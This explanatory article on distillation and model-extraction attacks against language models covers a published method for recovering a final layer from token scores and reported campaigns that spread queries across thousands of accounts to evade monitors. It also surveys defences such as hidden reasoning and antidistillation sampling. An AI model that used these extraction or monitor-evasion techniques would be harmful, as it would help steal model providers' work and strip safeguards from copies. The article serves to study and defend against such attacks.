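Oliynyk and colleagues tested how well wrong labels protect a model when they are rare. They allowed about 1% of the labels to change and tried two defences, one that adds noise to each input before classifying it and one that bases the label on the region around the input. In most cases, the copied model's performance fell by no more than 1%. They conclude that no current defence that acts on the answers or the training can protect image classifiers that return only labels. Their experiments support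 this conclusion for rare wrong labels. However, they did not test MISLEADER, which changes how the whole model answers and lowered the accuracy of copies made from labels by much more.

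## Can language models be protected by hiding part of their output?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it acts as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them. It gives every token a probability and then picks one. The text a customer receives is therefore a series of hard labels, and the probabilities are confidence scores.

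Copying works much as it does for image classifiers, although researchers usually call the substitute the student and the target the teacher. If an answer consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the student's loss is

L = −[ ln q(x₁) + ln q(x₂) + … + ln q(xₙ) ],

where q(xₜ) is the probability that the student gives to token xₜ after the question and all the earlier tokens. This is the hard-label loss for an image, added up over a whole answer.

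However, the student can learn far more from an answer than from a label. An accept-or-reject label carries at most one bit, while a 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 1,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 16,600 bits. Real text carries much less because it is predictable, but a worked solution still shows the student how to get from the question to the result.

A company that copies a language model wants abilities such as writing software or solving maths problems, so it cares about accuracy, not fidelity. Unlike a spammer studying a filter, it has no use for the target's mistakes. It can throw away wrong answers, add data from elsewhere and continue training the student by other methods. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the company obtains and how much computing power the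 company has.

### A layer recovered from the scores

Some services used to return a few token probabilities along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to recover part of OpenAI's models exactly. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W h.

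W is a table of weights with one row per token and d columns. Because d is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores cannot vary freely. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, d is 1 and W is (1, 2, 3). Every list of scores is then a multiple of (1, 2, 3), such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15). Anyone who sees a few of these lists can tell that a single number generates them all, and can work out W except for its scale. For a real model, the attacker collects more than d lists and finds d by calculating how many independent directions they span. Those directions determine W up to an unknown d-by-d transformation.

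The researchers recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack combined the few scores the service returned with a feature that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and OpenAI stopped this feature from affecting the scores it returned. The layer cannot generate text on its own, so anyone who wants to copy a model's abilities has to train another model on its text.

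### Campaigns against commercial models

Some AI companies, including OpenAI, offer tools that let business customers distil their models, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The companies object when others do it without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help build or improve another model. CNAS uses the term more narrowly, for extraction that benefits a foreign adversary or entities tied to one. A US company that copied a US rival's model this way would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

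Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for other models' answers, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
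| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic says that a single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless, but that the pattern across prompts revealed the copying. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt would arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Similar mixing weakened the monitors that Khilar tested.

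Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other firms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google also reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. A White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

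In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

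DeepSeek has disputed an earlier version of the charge. After it released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, critics alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* that year that DeepSeek's researchers had told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its web training data would have included some AI-generated text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the early allegations as rebutted, though they resurfaced in 2026.

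Outsiders can check little of the newer evidence. Anthropic listed the kinds of records it had used but did not publish them. It also has a stake, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for only about 1% of Anthropic's total.

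Sources also disagree about how unusual the behaviour is. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and The Decoder mocked AI companies for complaining about data theft. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) mentions speculation that some labs train their commercial models partly on direct competitors' reasoning.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps make especially good training material, and the Frontier Model Forum counts attempts to obtain them among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full reasoning and return only a summary with the final answer. This is output obfuscation, comparable to having a classifier return a label without its scores.

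Copiers have still managed to draw out the hidden text. OpenAI disclosed one campaign on September 30, 2026, and stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). That is an average of four per user, so a monitor that judged accounts separately would have had little evidence from each one. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

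OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

OpenAI described its progress since then in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning from the newer model, compared with 540,000 from the older one. The newer system scans more of the model's output for leaked reasoning and discards protected reasoning if someone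 edits an earlier part of the conversation.

The 0.2% figure applies to the attacks that OpenAI tried. A copier with a new method might do much better, and OpenAI had called the July method novel.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in real traffic, citing early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate may leave out copiers that Anthropic has not detected.

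### Do copiers need the exact reasoning?

Hiding the reasoning protects a model only if a student model learns more from the exact text than from the summary and the answer. OpenAI tested this on coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei reports that students trained on exact reasoning outperformed students trained on high-level summaries. The advantage remained after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the correct ones more likely.

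Javaheri and colleagues reached a different conclusion on maths problems. Their main test used a student with 3 billion parameters and an open teacher with 14 billion, whose full reasoning they could read. One copy of the student learned from the full reasoning, and another learned from approximate reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second copy did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two did essentially equally well on the two harder sets of problems, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

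The results were much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The attack also worked on Gemini Flash 3.6, but the team had none of that model's full reasoning for comparison.

Reinforcement learning can close the gap because it needs only occasional successes to build on. If a student solves a problem with probability p, it will solve it at least once in k tries with probability

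1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the student has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 6% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 tries, so reinforcement learning will usually have no correct answer to reinforce. If the chance per try is 5%, that figure rises to 96%. Distillation therefore only needs to raise the student's success rate from near zero to a few percent, and approximate reasoning may be enough for that. In most of the researchers' comparisons, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy more than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning raised it most.

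The two findings do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's students apparently learned from the summaries as they were, while the other team's students learned from reconstructions. The tasks also differed, and OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. A rival company with ample computing power would probably train its student more heavily, which favours the second result. But Javaheri and colleagues could not run reinforcement learning on students above 3 billion parameters, and they leave open whether summaries are as useful to much larger ones.

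Some of the campaigns would have worked even if no reasoning had leaked. About four fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted came from MiniMax, which wanted coding and tool use. The code and tool commands can't be hidden, because customers need them to use the service. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A grade contains no reasoning, but reinforcement learning needs grades to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

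### Text that makes a poor teacher

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but alters it so that students learn less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, applies to text the idea behind defences that alter a classifier's scores to misdirect the substitute's training. The owner takes a small stand-in for the student, with parameters θ, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly it does on some task, such as maths. Training the stand-in on token x moves its parameters in the direction ∇ln q(x). This changes the loss in proportion to

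Δ(x) = ∇ℓ · ∇ln q(x) ≈ [ ln q(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − ln q(x; θ) ] / ε.

A positive Δ means that learning this token would make the student worse at the task. The right-hand side is easy to calculate, because it compares the stand-in's ordinary probabilities with those of a version shifted slightly in the harmful direction. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(λΔ(x)),

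where p(x) is its normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the next word could be "so", with a probability of 60% and Δ = −1, or "but", with a probability of 40% and Δ = 1. With λ = 0.3, the probabilities become 45% and 55%, so the teacher now slightly prefers the more harmful word.

Running the stand-in for every token makes the service more expensive. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the altered reasoning also sometimes switched to another language when the question was in English. That paper's method avoids the extra runs by training a small add-on to the teacher in advance, with a single setting that controls its strength. Copiers can also use oddities in the text to identify altered answers and filter them out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to make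 the alterations harder to detect.

Several tests suggest that antidistillation sampling is much weaker against a copier who adapts to it. The copier in *The Distillation Game* (2026) only changes how much weight each existing answer gets in training. This alone made the defence substantially less effective than tests with passive copiers had indicated.

Javaheri and colleagues tried the defence at three strengths, again adding reinforcement learning. The weakest setting lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, the middle one by 30% and the strongest by 86%. All three produced worse students before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one trained without any distillation. The strongest setting did lasting harm, but mainly because the teacher performed so badly. Javaheri and colleagues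 doubt that any company would accept even the 10% loss. Their student had only half a billion parameters, so larger students might respond differently.

Changing the style of the text may be harder to undo than changing individual tokens. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), the defended teacher mixes several writing styles. Students trained on its reasoning did worse at school-level maths problems, even when the attacker first ran the text through an older program that replaced words and reordered sentences. The paper also has a more modern attacker, who rewrites the text with a general-purpose language model, but it assumes this attacker does not know which styles the defence uses. A defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would have to assume that the attacker does know them.

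*DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences, but only against copiers who train on everything they receive. A copier could instead filter the output, for example by checking the answers to maths problems and discarding the wrong ones, so the paper treats its results as upper bounds on the protection. Real copiers may already do something similar. The US agencies report that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures.

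### What customers lose

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning from the customers who pay for it. When a model carries out a long task on its own, its reasoning often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. A customer who can read it may be able to stop the model before it deletes something important. O'Shei admits that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that without it a faulty process will run unnoticed for longer.

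The companies return summaries of the reasoning, which Javaheri and colleagues describe as an attempt to protect it while keeping some transparency. Summaries can also keep passwords and other sensitive details in the reasoning from reaching the reader. The companies argue that secrecy makes the world safer as well. OpenAI says that exact reasoning would pass on abilities useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

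The safety argument is strongest for dangerous abilities and does little to justify hiding the reasoning behind an ordinary office task. Summaries only partly resolve O'Shei's objection, because a customer cannot compare them with the full reasoning to see what is missing. More detailed summaries would help customers check the reasoning, but if Javaheri and colleagues are right, they would also make the model easier to copy.

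Those researchers prefer defences that look for patterns across many queries, although they acknowledge that this is difficult when copiers spread their work over many accounts. They also think refusing whole subjects is sometimes justified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival from copying its abilities in that field, and the researchers think the loss to honest users is acceptable there. They don't think this would work for mathematics, where a request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a copier.
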